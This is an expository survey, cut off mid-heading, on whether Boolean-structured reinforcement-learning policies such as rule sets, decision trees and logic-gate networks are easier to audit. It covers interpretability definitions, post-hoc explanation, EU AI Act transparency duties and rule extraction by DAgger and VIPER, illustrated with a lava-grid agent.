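# Are Boolean-structured decision policies easier for people to inspect and audit?

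## Decision policies and Boolean models

A decision policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. An engineer may write one by hand, such as a thermostat rule that switches the heating on below 19 degrees. Machine learning instead produces policies through training, usually as neural networks whose inner workings people find hard to follow. Some researchers therefore build policies with a Boolean structure, made of yes-or-no tests on the situation joined by AND, OR and NOT. They say that a person can read these policies, check them and find their faults. How far that is true matters to anyone who has to approve a learned policy before it steers a car or runs a factory.

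Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns reward. At each step the agent observes a *state*, a description of its situation, and takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and yields a number, the *reward*. *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation* (McCarthy, Nair and colleagues, 2022) uses a small five-by-five grid in which an agent must reach a goal and avoid lava. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right. Stepping into lava ends the episode with a reward of −1. Reaching the goal earns 1, plus up to 0.9 more for a short route, and every other step earns 0. The *return* is the total reward of an episode, here 1.9 at best, and training changes the policy to increase the expected return. A policy is written as a function π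 that gives an action π(s) = a for each state s or, where the choice is partly random, as a set of probabilities π(a | s) of taking each action a in state s. An agent can also learn its policy from examples, by imitating a person or another policy.

The agent in that grid receives a picture of the board, and a neural network turns the picture into an action. Such a network multiplies the observed numbers by learned weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this over several layers. Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, report over 70,000 multiply-and-add operations per action for the network controllers of one simulated running robot. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a driving network with three layers of 600 nodes and some smaller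 layers. An auditor can print out every weight in such a network, but a single weight has no meaning of its own. Hirota, Sane and Paleja (2026), in *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees*, write that people cannot trace the logic because there are too many nonlinear computations and because the quantities passed between layers correspond to nothing a human overseer would recognise.

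### Predicates and thresholds

A logical policy starts from *predicates*, which are yes-or-no tests on the state, such as "speed at least 3". For the lava grid, McCarthy and colleagues recorded what lies in each square of a three-by-two patch in front of the agent (lava, wall, goal or nothing), which gives tests like "the square ahead is lava". *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Luo, 2019) uses predicates with placeholders for objects. For example, on(X, Y) means that block X rests on block Y, and filling in specific blocks, as in on(a, b), gives a yes-or-no test.

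Those predicates have meaningful names because people chose them. In *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025), a neural encoder instead invents the predicates while the policy trains, so one rule for an agent in a corridor with doors reads "turn right if a_5 and a_8". The paper also defines each invented predicate in terms of the squares the agent sees. Without those definitions, a reader can parse the rule but can't tell when the agent will turn.

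Many states consist of numbers, and logic needs bits. The common bridge is *thermometer encoding*. The designer fixes thresholds τ₁ < τ₂ < … < τ_B and replaces a number x by the answers to B questions:

E(x) = [x ≥ τ₁, x ≥ τ₂, …, x ≥ τ_B]

With thresholds at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a speed of 3.4 becomes 11100 because it reaches the first three thresholds but not the last two. A speed of 2.6 becomes 11000, which differs from the code for 3.4 by one bit, and a speed of 0.5 becomes 00000, which differs from it by three. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) justifies the encoding on the grounds that close values differ in few bits and distant values in many. Ordinary binary notation lacks this property because going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) changes all three digits.

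Designers place the thresholds in different ways. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) describes thresholds spaced evenly between 0 and 1. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks* sets them so that each interval holds a similar share of the training data. Kresse and Lampert use 63 per input, packed more closely around the average. The choice matters to an auditor because the policy receives the same bits for any two values between the same thresholds. With the five thresholds above, for example, 3.1 and 3.9 are the same speed. The encoding also allows bit patterns that can never occur. Of the 32 possible strings of five bits, only six are valid codes, and 00100 would describe a speed that is at least 3 but not at least 2. The encoding can also produce many predicates, such as the 23,688 for a simulated humanoid with 376 observed quantities and 63 thresholds for each.

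### One policy in several forms

A single small policy can serve to show the logical forms. It comes from McCarthy and colleagues, who wrote it to illustrate a format and did not extract it from their agent:

TURN if lava is ahead, OR if a wall is ahead AND the left square is empty; otherwise FORWARD.

Let L stand for "lava ahead", W for "wall ahead" and E for "left square empty". McCarthy and colleagues use a separate set of rules to decide whether TURN means left or right.

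A *rule set* in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF) is an OR of ANDs. The example already has this form: TURN if and only if L ∨ (W ∧ E), where ∨ means OR and ∧ means AND. Each AND is a rule. Satisfying any one rule triggers the action, and the order of the rules doesn't matter.

A *decision tree* asks one question at a time and lets the answer determine the next question. The questions sit at the nodes and the actions at the ends of the branches, the leaves:

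```
lava ahead?
  yes -> TURN
  no  -> wall ahead?
           no  -> FORWARD
           yes -> left square empty?
                    yes -> TURN
                    no  -> FORWARD
```

Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is an AND of answers, so a reader can convert the tree into a rule set by collecting the paths that end in TURN. This gives L ∨ (¬L ∧ W ∧ E), where ¬ means NOT, and this simplifies to the formula above.

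A *decision list* is a chain of rules in a fixed order, such as "if L, then TURN; else if W and E, then TURN; else FORWARD." The order matters because a rule applies only when every rule before it has failed. To understand the tenth rule, a reader has to keep in mind that the first nine have failed.

A *logic-gate network* is a layered circuit. The example needs an AND gate for W and E, whose output goes into an OR gate together with L. (In a strictly layered circuit, a third gate passes L through the first layer unchanged.) *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to train such circuits by gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. Every neuron is one of the 16 possible two-input gates, and there are no weights. Each answer has several output gates, and the network picks the answer whose gates output the most ones.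 Kresse and Lampert replace the gates with small lookup tables, each of which stores one output bit for every combination of its inputs. A table with two inputs is an ordinary gate; their standard tables have six inputs and so hold 64 bits. Anyone can check a single table, but their standard controller contains about 2,000 of them.

All four forms can express any Boolean function of the predicates, but their lengths can differ greatly, so you can't infer a policy's size from the fact that it is Boolean. For example, a policy that turns when an odd number of ten predicates are true needs 512 rules as a rule set, one for each combination that meets the condition, but only nine exclusive-or gates as a circuit.

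The most explicit description of a policy is a *truth table*, which lists the action for every state. Three predicates allow eight combinations, but only six can occur because lava and a wall are never both ahead.

| Lava ahead (L) | Wall ahead (W) | Left empty (E) | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | TURN | avoids the lava |
| yes | no | no | TURN | avoids the lava |
| no | yes | yes | TURN | turns from the wall |
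| no | yes | no | FORWARD | walks into the wall |
| no | no | yes | FORWARD | moves on |
| no | no | no | FORWARD | moves on |

In the fourth row, the agent has a wall in front of it and something other than an empty square to its left. Neither rule fires, so the policy defaults to FORWARD. The wall blocks the agent, so the state stays the same and the agent keeps pushing against the wall until the episode runs out of steps. McCarthy and colleagues' trained network also sometimes walked into walls, which they call "a wasteful action", in contrast to the catastrophe of stepping into lava. Their reward scheme does not directly penalize walking into walls. None of the predicates concern the goal, so the policy keeps the agent out of the lava in all six states in the table but never steers it towards the goal.

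A truth table lists a policy's decision for every combination of predicate values, but the number of rows doubles with each added predicate, so twenty predicates give over a million rows. People cannot read a table that large, so they read shorter forms of the policy and have to work out the rows themselves.

### The claim and its three versions

Verma and colleagues made an early and influential case for readable policies in 2018. They searched for driving policies written as short programs and called the results "compact and human-readable by construction". Their main example controls the accelerator of a simulated racing car using two of its 29 sensors. With some patience, a reader can work out that the program brings the engine-speed reading to 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, and to 0.40 otherwise. Both branches use the same three constants (3.97, 0.01 and 48.79) to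 correct the error. The program is much easier to read than a neural network with three layers of 600 nodes, but it is much harder to tell from it how the car will behave in a sharp bend. Verma and colleagues offered the program itself as evidence of interpretability, which they wrote "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments".

A year later, Jiang and Luo argued for policies in first-order logic, whose predicates take objects as arguments. They wrote that with an interpretable policy "we can check whether an AI system is safe", whether it complies with law and ethics, and where its bugs are.

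Researchers still claim that Boolean-structured policies are easier to understand. Baugh and colleagues call their logical policies "highly interpretable", and *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) calls decision trees trained directly by reinforcement learning interpretable. Hirota and colleagues write of trees and rule lists that "humans can confidently and easily understand their behavior", and expect this to make debugging and legal analysis easier. But they say the tree has to be sparse, because a massive diagram is confusing too. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) describes programs that choose between scheduling heuristics as human-readable "and therefore more interpretable than neural policies", but it doesn't test that inference with people, leaving human-subject studies to future work. Kresse and Lampert are more careful,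 saying that their circuits make "some aspects" of a policy easy to interpret, namely which inputs matter and at which thresholds. For the humanoid, on average only 275 of the 376 inputs were connected to the circuit. An auditor can therefore be certain that the remaining inputs have no influence on the action, which is useful to know but far from an explanation of how the robot walks.

It also matters whether people inspect the policy itself or a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates a trained policy while the original still makes the decisions. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 54 works that learn an understandable policy directly and 34 that fit a surrogate. The rules of McCarthy and colleagues are a surrogate. A person who reads a surrogate learns about the original policy only as far as the imitation is accurate.

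Advocates tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. The most modest, made by phrases like "human-readable by construction", is that a person can read through the model, know what every symbol means and understand the whole. Whether this is true depends on the model's names and length at least as much as on its logic. A rule about a_5 and a_8 is not readable in this sense because the names don't tell the reader what they refer to. Length can also be a problem, and Saulières mentions a method whose policies need so many logical clauses that they become harder to interpret.

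A stronger claim is that the behaviour is predictable, meaning that a person who knows the state can work out the action. This takes a few seconds for the lava policy. A policy in *Scheduling That Speaks* requires arithmetic, because the program picks one heuristic if 1.00 plus a weighted sum of five features is above zero. The signs of the weights show which features favour the heuristic, but a reader has to do the sum to learn whether it is picked. Predicting many steps is harder still, because each action changes the next state and the reader must also know how the environment responds. Hirota and colleagues criticise ordinary trees on this point because they give one action at a time, while people think in plans.

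Jiang and Luo's hope of checking whether a system is safe amounts to a third claim, that its dangers can be found. To find them, a reader has to work out which states to check. Most people would correctly say what the lava policy does with a wall ahead and the left square blocked, if asked about that case. But if asked only whether the policy has a fault, they would first have to think of the case, which no rule mentions and only the word "otherwise" covers. They would also have to know that walking into a wall gets the agent nowhere, a fact about the grid that the policy doesn't state. Software can do part of this search without a readable model. A solver can look for a bad state in a circuit of 2,000 tables that no person could follow. Verma and colleagues accordingly list verification as a benefit in addition to interpretability.

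## What an audit asks of a policy and what interpretability means

Auditors usually ask specific questions about a policy, such as whether a car brakes for cyclists or whether an insulin pump can ever dose a patient whose blood sugar is already low. They rarely need to know whether the policy is interpretable in general. The specific questions take very different amounts of work to answer, and a policy that makes one easy to answer may not help answer another.

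### The questions

Some audit questions concern a single state, such as whether the car brakes when it is travelling at 40 km/h and a cyclist is 15 metres ahead. The auditor can answer this by evaluating π(s) once, which is as easy with a neural network as with a rule set. Reading the policy helps only to explain why it returns that action.

The answer to "In which states does the pump stop the insulin?" is a set of states, {s : π(s) = stop}. Evaluating the policy once only tells the auditor whether one state belongs to that set. To find the whole set, the auditor needs to search over states or have a compact description of the set. A rule set can provide that description. In the lava policy, for example, L ∨ (W ∧ E) describes all the states in which the agent turns.

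A safety auditor often asks whether the policy ever takes action X in some region R of the state space, for example whether a car ever accelerates while a pedestrian is within ten metres. A single example proves that it does, but proving that it doesn't requires covering every state in R. A year of test drives without an example is consistent with either answer.

Other questions concern features that a policy should not use. Suppose a policy sets drug doses in intensive care, and the auditor wants to know whether it uses the patient's insurance status. It does if two states that differ only in insurance status lead to different doses. If no predicate mentions insurance, no such pair exists, and the auditor can answer the question by reading the policy. If a predicate does mention insurance, there may still be no such pair, because a formula such as (F ∧ P) ∨ (¬F ∧ P) contains the insurance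 predicate F but always equals P. A policy that doesn't use insurance status can still use something correlated with it, such as the patient's postcode.

The hardest question is whether the policy reaches its goal without harm over a whole episode, such as whether the insulin pump keeps a patient's glucose in the safe range overnight. Nobody can answer this from the policy alone, because the policy doesn't describe how glucose responds to insulin. The auditor also needs a model of the environment, which gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. Without a model, the auditor has to run the policy in a simulator or in the world and observe what happens.

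*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) adds a question that falls between these, namely how often the policy does X. It imagines a music recommender that works well, except that it answers 10% of requests with the same song, *The Final Countdown*. No single choice is wrong, so an explanation of any one choice would miss the fault. The paper also mentions robotaxis that learned to brake unnecessarily hard near bicyclists. It expresses a behaviour as a number m(π) that is larger the more strongly the policy shows that behaviour. For the taxis, m(π) could be the average probability of hard braking over a fixed collection of observations with a bicyclist nearby. Computing this average takes many evaluations of the policy but no model of the environment. However, a fixed collection may leave out situations that the policy itself brings about.

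An auditor who can write down R and X exactly can leave the search to software, but often nobody can write them down exactly. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, place questions about self-driving cars on a spectrum from general curiosity about the cars' decisions to a specific list of scenarios, such as sensor inputs that make a car leave the road by 10 centimetres. A property like "safe urban driving", for which no complete list of scenarios exists, falls between the two. They argue that people need interpretability because of such gaps in the formal statement of a problem. On this view, reading a policy is most useful for finding faults that nobody thought to specify.

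### Simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency

The most widely used definitions of interpretability come from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton complained that authors call models interpretable without saying what they mean. He separates three kinds of transparency, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its models by them.

A model has *simulatability* if a person can contemplate all of it at once. In practice, the person should be able to take an input and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton notes that this could refer to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one input, and that a large model can need little work per input. A full decision tree that is ten questions deep contains 1,023 questions, but any one state needs only ten answers. A person may therefore be able to work out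 one action by hand (*local* simulatability) but not take in the whole policy (*global* simulatability). Local simulatability is enough to follow a single decision, but an auditor who wants to rule out a behaviour by reading the policy needs global simulatability.

*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. "Diastolic blood pressure over 150" meets this standard, but an invented predicate such as a_5 does not until someone works out what it refers to. Logic-gate networks can also fall short, because the output of a gate in the middle of the circuit may not correspond to anything people have a word for. Lipton also warns that a part can look meaningful and still mislead, because its meaning depends on the other parts. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also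 includes old age. A rule deep in a decision list can mislead in the same way, because it applies only when the earlier rules do not.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns properties of the training method, such as whether it provably converges and reaches a unique solution. An auditor can't use it to answer any of the questions above about a finished policy, but it affects how long an audit stays valid, because a policy that engineers retrain every month may come out different each time.

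Lipton concludes that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable", since a compact neural network can be more transparent than an unwieldy rule list. This directly challenges the claim that policies are readable because they are Boolean. Boolean structure could still help when comparing policies of the same size, but experiments would have to test that.

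Lipton excluded reinforcement learning from his discussion. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) applied his definitions to it in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* and found them not very informative about a system as a whole. They prefer to assess the inputs, the models of the environment and the reward, and the decision rule separately. Under this approach, a system can have a simulatable decision rule but inputs that nobody can interpret, as with a short rule set whose predicates come from a neural encoder.

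### Three ways to test a claim of interpretability

Doshi-Velez and Kim observed that researchers often simply assert that a class of models is interpretable, on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evidence.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests real users on the real task, which gives the most direct evidence but is the most expensive. For example, researchers could give safety engineers a braking policy with known faults and count how many they find. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the result with how well people do when another person gives the explanation.

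*Human-grounded* evaluation uses a simplified task, often with lay volunteers. In *forward simulation*, volunteers receive the model and an input and predict the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they also see the output and say what would need to change for the model to give a different one. They can also choose the better of two explanations, although people can prefer an explanation without understanding it.

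*Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a *proxy*, such as the number of rules, and shows that a model scores well on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of models or the proxy.

Forward simulation, in which people predict a policy's actions, is a natural test, but it measures performance on the one audit question that an auditor can always answer by running the policy instead of reading it. A good score matters to an audit only if people who can predict single actions are also better at finding bad ones, which researchers have to test separately.

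### Explaining a black box or replacing it

Glanois and colleagues call interpretability a passive quality of a model. They use explainability to mean something people do to a model from outside, usually after training, to clarify its decisions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) draws a similar line between *intrinsic* and *post-hoc* interpretability. A small decision tree that controls a car is intrinsically interpretable, while a surrogate tree fitted to a neural network that controls the car is a post-hoc explanation, though the two trees may look identical.

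In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that post-hoc explanation of black-box models is the wrong approach wherever mistakes can do serious harm. An explanation that always matched the model could replace it, so if people still need the model, the explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

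An explanation model can also match another model's outputs while misrepresenting how it reaches them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Because both features correlate with race in the data, an explanation model could imitate the predictions fairly well with a rule about race. An auditor who relied on that explanation would wrongly conclude that the original model uses race. Adding an explanation model also makes troubleshooting harder, because either model could be at fault.

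The argument depends on a readable model performing about as well as the black box. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. When Rudin and others predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. They gained more from being able to interpret the results, which exposed errors in the data. A three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that takes more than 130 factors. Both examples are predictions from tables of data, whereas a controller may have to steer from camera images, and Rudin grants that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) ask what people should do if post-hoc explanations don't work and interpretable models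 don't scale.

The main reply to Rudin is that an explanation can be inexact and still useful. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that scientists have never insisted on strict fidelity and routinely distort their theories on purpose to make them easier to work with. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, add that people rely on human experts whose stated reasons often don't match how they reached their judgement. They also cite an experiment in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with heat maps of the image regions that influenced the AI than with the black box alone. The heat maps made them more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

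This is a good defence of explanations for a doctor who has to accept or reject one output, but a much weaker one for an audit. Hatherley and colleagues concede that post-hoc explanations may not reliably reveal when a system relies on a spurious correlation, which is the kind of fault an auditor is looking for. A simplification also leaves out exceptions, and those are what an auditor needs to find when asking "does it ever do X in R?" A surrogate can suggest where to test the original policy, but it cannot show that the policy has no faults unless someone has bounded the disagreements between the two.

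### From one step to a whole episode

Rudin and Lipton wrote mainly about models that make one prediction at a time. A policy acts repeatedly, so small errors add up. If a surrogate picks the same action as the original in 90% of states, and disagreements are independent from step to step, the chance that the two agree throughout a 50-step episode is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 99% agreement per step, the chance is about 61%. Real disagreements are not independent and many are harmless, so these figures only illustrate that a high per-step score can be a poor guide to behavior over a whole episode.

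A policy's actions also affect which states it reaches. Lipton describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, these patients would get less treatment, and the prediction would stop being true. A policy can cause a similar problem at every step, because one unusual action leads to an unusual state, which may be unlike anything in the training data. This is especially a risk for surrogates because they learn only from states that the original policy visited in the example runs, as Milani and colleagues note.

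Even a perfectly readable policy can behave in ways that surprise its readers. For example, a car follows another that drives at a constant speed. Once a second, the car behind applies one rule: if the gap is under 20 metres, slow down by 2 metres per second; otherwise, speed up by 2 metres per second. It then drives at the new speed until it applies the rule again. The table shows what happens when both cars start at the same speed, with a gap of either 26 metres or an apparently safer 40 metres.

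| Second | Gap (m), start at 26 | Closing speed (m/s) | Gap (m), start at 40 | Closing speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 24 | 2 | 38 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 34 | 4 |
| 3 | 14 | 6 | 28 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 7 | 10 | −2 | crash | |

Starting 26 metres behind the car in front, the car comes within 8 metres of it, falls back, and repeats the cycle every 12 seconds. Starting from 40 metres, it has more time to build up speed and crashes in the seventh second. The rule has one predicate, and it is easy to tell what the car does in any state. The policy also passes a sensible safety check, since it never accelerates with a gap under 20 metres. It fails because the rule ignores the closing speed, which a reader will notice only by thinking about how cars move.

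Hirota and colleagues' point that people think in plans has some experimental support. In the first experiment in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people watched an agent play the strategy game StarCraft II and wrote 240 explanations of its behaviour. The explanations mostly referred to a later action that the current one would make possible, such as training soldiers now to attack later.

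Researchers have paid much less attention to explaining episodes than to explaining single actions or whole policies. Rachum and colleagues pool three surveys and count 105 papers that explain single actions, 192 that explain policies and only 11 that explain trajectories, the sequences of states and actions in an episode. They class readable policies as explanations of a whole policy. Milani and colleagues instead group readable policies with methods that show which features led to an action, and reserve the term "policy-level" for descriptions of long-term behaviour. The two classifications are compatible because a rule set covers every state but specifies only the next action.

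The table below matches the audit questions to the kind of interpretability that would help with each.

| Audit question | What an answer takes | Interpretability that helps | Can a surrogate answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it do in state s? | One evaluation | None for the action; local simulatability and decomposability for the reason | Not needed for the action; its reason may differ from the original's |
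| In which states does it do X? | A search over states, or a compact formula | Global simulatability and decomposability | Approximately |
| Does it ever do X in region R? | One example for yes; coverage of all of R for no | Global simulatability if the policy is small; otherwise software has to search | It can suggest examples but not rule them out |
| Does it use feature F? | A check that F is absent, or a search for two states that differ only in F | Decomposability | No, because it may use different features |
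| How often does it do X? | Many evaluations on representative states | Little; counting is more reliable than reading | Approximately, but running the original is better |
| Does it reach the goal without harm? | A model of the environment, or trials | Global simulatability plus an understanding of the environment | No, unless its errors are bounded over whole episodes |

### What European law requires

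Article 13 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products, to make them transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover each system's capabilities, limitations and foreseeable risks. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a system effectively while it is in use, which includes understanding its limits, noticing malfunctions, guarding against over-reliance, and overriding or stopping it. Neither article requires a readable model or sets a measure of interpretability. A provider could meet both with a neural network and good documentation, while a Boolean policy would still need usable instructions and a way to stop it.

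These duties don't apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the European Union's AI Act, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (updated October 2026), the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and says that the amendment only provided more time.

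The Act covers some controllers only indirectly. The amendment moved machinery into the part of Annex I that already included cars, where most of the high-risk rules don't apply directly. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the European Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules.

Under the Act, a system that follows official harmonised standards is presumed to comply, and those standards could eventually define how transparent a system must be. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, after missing deadlines in April and August 2025.

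## Extracting rules from a trained network

An engineer with a working neural policy can turn it into rules by imitation, or *distillation*. A training algorithm fits a *student*, such as a decision tree or a rule set, to choose the same actions as the network, which is called the *expert* or teacher. The engineer can then use the student as a surrogate for inspecting the network or deploy it in the network's place.

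The usual measure of success is *fidelity*, the share of states in which the student picks the same action as the expert, but this figure means little unless you know where the states came from.

### From behaviour cloning to VIPER

The simplest method is *behaviour cloning*. The engineer runs the expert for many episodes, records each state with the expert's action, and fits a student to the pairs as in any classification problem. The weakness, again, is that all the states come from the expert's runs. A driving network that keeps to the middle of its lane produces no examples of returning from the verge, so a student that drifts there tends to drift further.

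A student that errs with probability ε in the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average in an episode of T steps (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*). With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, that is an average of up to 25 mistakes, compared with half a mistake if the errors were independent.

Their remedy is an algorithm called *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation:

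1. Run the expert and record the states it visits, with its action in each.
2. Fit a student to the records.
3. Run the student. For each state it visits, look up the action the expert would have taken there, and add the pair to the records.
4. Fit a new student to all the records so far, and go back to step 3.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the student that does best in validation.

The student drives and the expert labels each state with the right action, so the records include the edge of the road as well as the middle of the lane. Labelling thousands of unusual states is tedious for a human expert but quick for a neural network. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra loss then grows with uTε instead of T²ε, where ε is now the error of the best available student on the pooled records. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately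 afterwards. On a wide road u is small because the expert soon recovers. Beside a cliff u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than before.

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled existing networks into about 40,000 students (trees, linear rules and small networks). They mainly wanted to compare the students' size and running time, but they also found that DAgger produced better students than behaviour cloning on both simple control tasks and simulated robots.

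DAgger still treats all disagreements alike, although some are harmless and others fatal. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use information that many networks already provide. V(s) is the return to expect from state s if the expert acts throughout. Q(s, a) is the return to expect if the policy takes action a once and the expert acts from then on. Their algorithm, *Q-DAgger*, weights each state by

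w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where the minimum runs over all actions a. The weight is the loss from the worst possible action in that state. It is large in *critical states*, where one mistake can forfeit everything that follows, and close to zero where any action will do.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the records from the lava grid contain 100 states. In five of them lava is ahead and the expert turns, and in the other 95 the floor is open and the expert moves forward.

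| | Lava ahead | Open floor |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 5 | 95 |
| V(s) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Lowest Q(s, a) | −1.0 (forward, into the lava) | 1.7 (a needless turn) |
| Weight | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Share of total weight | 60% | 40% |

One student always moves forward, so it agrees with the expert in 95 of 100 states but walks into lava whenever it meets any. Another always turns away from lava but also turns needlessly in ten of the open states, so it agrees in 90. The first student scores higher on plain agreement, but when the states are weighted, it is wrong on 60% of the total weight and the second on about 4%.

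*VIPER* is the version of Q-DAgger for decision trees. In each round it draws a new training set from the records, picking states with probability proportional to their weight, and fits a tree to it with the standard CART algorithm. In Bastani and colleagues' tests on the video game Pong, reaching the maximum score of 21 took a tree of 769 nodes with VIPER and 7,967 with DAgger. A score of 20 took 127 nodes with VIPER and 3,459 with DAgger. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees still leave room for improvement in the trade-off between size and performance.

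The method has three limits that matter for an audit. The performance guarantee for Q-DAgger doesn't carry over to trees, because it relies on convexity, a mathematical property that tree fitting lacks. VIPER uses a heuristic instead. Some networks also have no Q-function. For these, Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action, so the weight measures how unlikely the network is to choose an action, rather than how much harm the action would do. Finally, even a true Q-function counts only the harm that the reward counts. Bumping into a wall in the lava grid wastes a step, so a state with a wall ahead gets about the same low weight as open floor. VIPER gives no extra weight to a state for harm that the reward leaves out, so the tree may copy the expert less accurately there, even if that harm matters to an auditor.

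### Boolean rules for the lava agent

McCarthy and colleagues ran an early direct test of whether Boolean rules can summarize a neural policy. Their expert policy was a Rainbow DQN, an improved version of the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action a in state s and takes the action with the highest estimate. They trained it three times from different random starts. It reached the goal in 97.0% of test episodes, with an average return of 1.83 out of 1.9. In the remaining episodes, it either stepped into lava or got stuck until time ran out.

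The researchers ran each of the three agents on 500 new grids, for 1,500 episodes in total, and recorded the agent's action and the contents of the nearby squares at every step. This is behaviour cloning, since all the states come from the agent's own runs. A rule learner then looked for short rule sets in disjunctive normal form, trading accuracy against simplicity. The learner can only separate two classes, so they applied it in two stages, first to tell FORWARD from TURN and then to tell LEFT from RIGHT.

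| Predicted action | Rule | Agreement with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| TURN | lava ahead | 99% |
| TURN | wall ahead | 58% |
| RIGHT | wall on the left | 88% |
| RIGHT | goal on the right | 100% |
| RIGHT | lava ahead, and lava ahead to the right | 85% |
| RIGHT | lava ahead, left square empty, and square ahead to the right empty | 69% |

The turning rules predicted the agent's choice between FORWARD and TURN with 80% accuracy, which McCarthy and colleagues call good, but their F1 score for TURN was only 62%. F1 combines the share of predicted turns that really happened with the share of real turns that the rules predicted. The two figures imply that the rules correctly predicted a turn in about 16% of all steps and were wrong in 20%, so the agent turned in between 16% and 36% of steps. Always predicting FORWARD would therefore have been between 64% and 84% accurate, and may have beaten the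 rules.

One likely reason is that the network's input was the whole board, while the rules' predicates covered only a small patch of it. These predicates can't express, for example, that an agent turned because the goal was at the far side of the grid.

The agent didn't turn at 42% of the steps with a wall ahead, so the rule "wall ahead, so turn" can mislead someone who reads it without the figures into thinking that the agent avoids walls. A few stuck episodes may account for much of this percentage, because an agent that pushes against a wall until time runs out adds the same state to the data repeatedly. McCarthy and colleagues describe the rules about lava and walls as ones that the agent "should always follow". The wall rule is sensible as a standard for good behaviour, but it is a poor description of what this agent does.

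The lava rule has the opposite problem, because it matches the agent's behavior almost perfectly. The first stage has only two classes, so whenever the agent departed from "lava ahead, so turn", it moved forward into the lava, which ended the episode. The agent can't enter lava any other way, so the 1% of cases where the rule and the agent disagree are exactly the cases where the agent entered lava. 99% agreement is excellent for a person who wants to know what the agent usually does, but a safety auditor already knows that a decent agent usually avoids lava and wants to know when it doesn't.

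A rule learner that rewards simplicity will tend to leave out the exceptions, because describing them would take an extra rule such as "lava ahead, wall on the left and goal two squares away, so go forward", which makes the rule set longer and hardly changes its accuracy. An auditor would learn more from a list of the cases where the rules and the network disagree, with a picture of the board for each, than from the rules. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that global summaries can miss the nuance of particular decisions, and suggest sampling the agent's runs more carefully.

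### When fidelity and return part

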